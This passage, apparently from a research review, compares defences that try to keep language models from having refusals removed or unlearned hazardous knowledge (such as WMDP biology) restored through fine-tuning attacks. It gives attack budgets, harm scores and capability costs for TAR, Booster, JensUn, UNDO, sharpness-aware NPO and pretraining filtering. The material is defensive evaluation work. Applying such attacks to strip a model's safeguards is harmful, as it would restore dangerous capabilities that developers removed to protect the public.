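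One of those was TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the released weights so that the simulated attacks fail. Sharpness-aware unlearning is similar but simulates only a single small change to the weights. TAR reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the others. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of compute and care to train.

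A developer and an outsider can report conflicting but accurate results for the same defence if they test it against attacks of different strengths. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned scored at least 0.82.

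These tests concern refusal, not unlearning. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, and an attack only has to stop it refusing, so refusal should be easier to undo than good unlearning. The results for TAR and Booster therefore don't tell us how well JensUn or UNDO would resist the same attacks. They do show how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on who sets the attack budget, and every other defence in this section was tested with a budget chosen by its own developers.

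### The defences side by side

The table lists the largest attack reported for each defence, except that the row for sharpness-aware NPO covers only WMDP. Fan and colleagues also attacked that defence on MUSE with more examples, and it again resisted relearning better than plain NPO. The rows don't form a ranking because they differ in the model, the forgotten material, the attacker's data and the measure of success.

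| Defence | Largest attack reported | Result | Cost | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 60 forget-set examples, one pass (largest on WMDP) | WMDP biology from 26% to 55% (63% without the defence) | Two points of MMLU beyond NPO's own loss; an extra gradient per step | Developers; outside results less favourable |
| JensUn | 1,000 steps on two of five subjects | 9 of 60 held-out answers | About two points of MMLU, more on neighbouring facts; 15 minutes on two GPUs | Developers |
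| Layered unlearning | Fine-tuning on all but one part of the forget set | Protects earlier parts better than later ones | Up to 10% of retained accuracy; one run per part | Developers |
| UNDO | 500 steps on small models | Close to a model trained on filtered data | 60–80% of retraining compute; MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma-2-2B | Developers |
| Pretraining filter | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Stayed well below the unfiltered model | Under 1% of training compute, but only before training | Developers; one outside test less favourable |
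| TAR (refusal) | Nine attacks, 40 trials each | Worst harm 0.76 instead of 0.88 | MMLU-Pro 18% instead of about 45% | Outsiders |

Step counts are especially misleading. The attack on filtering took ten times as many steps as the attack on JensUn, and each of its steps processed 16 long passages rather than short questions. If a JensUn question and its answer take about 40 tokens and the batch size was also 16, the JensUn attack used about 640,000 tokens and the attack on filtering used nearly 500 times as many. Most of the JensUn tokens were repeats of the same few questions.

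The models that O'Brien and colleagues released allow a better comparison. Researchers could apply each unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then attack the resulting models and the filtered model with the same search over settings. The filtered model would serve as an approximate retain-only reference for knowledge from pretraining. Such a reference has so far been too expensive for most studies to build. If an unlearned model kept its general abilities and needed as much fine-tuning as the filtered model to reach the same score, it could fairly be compared to a model that never learned the material.
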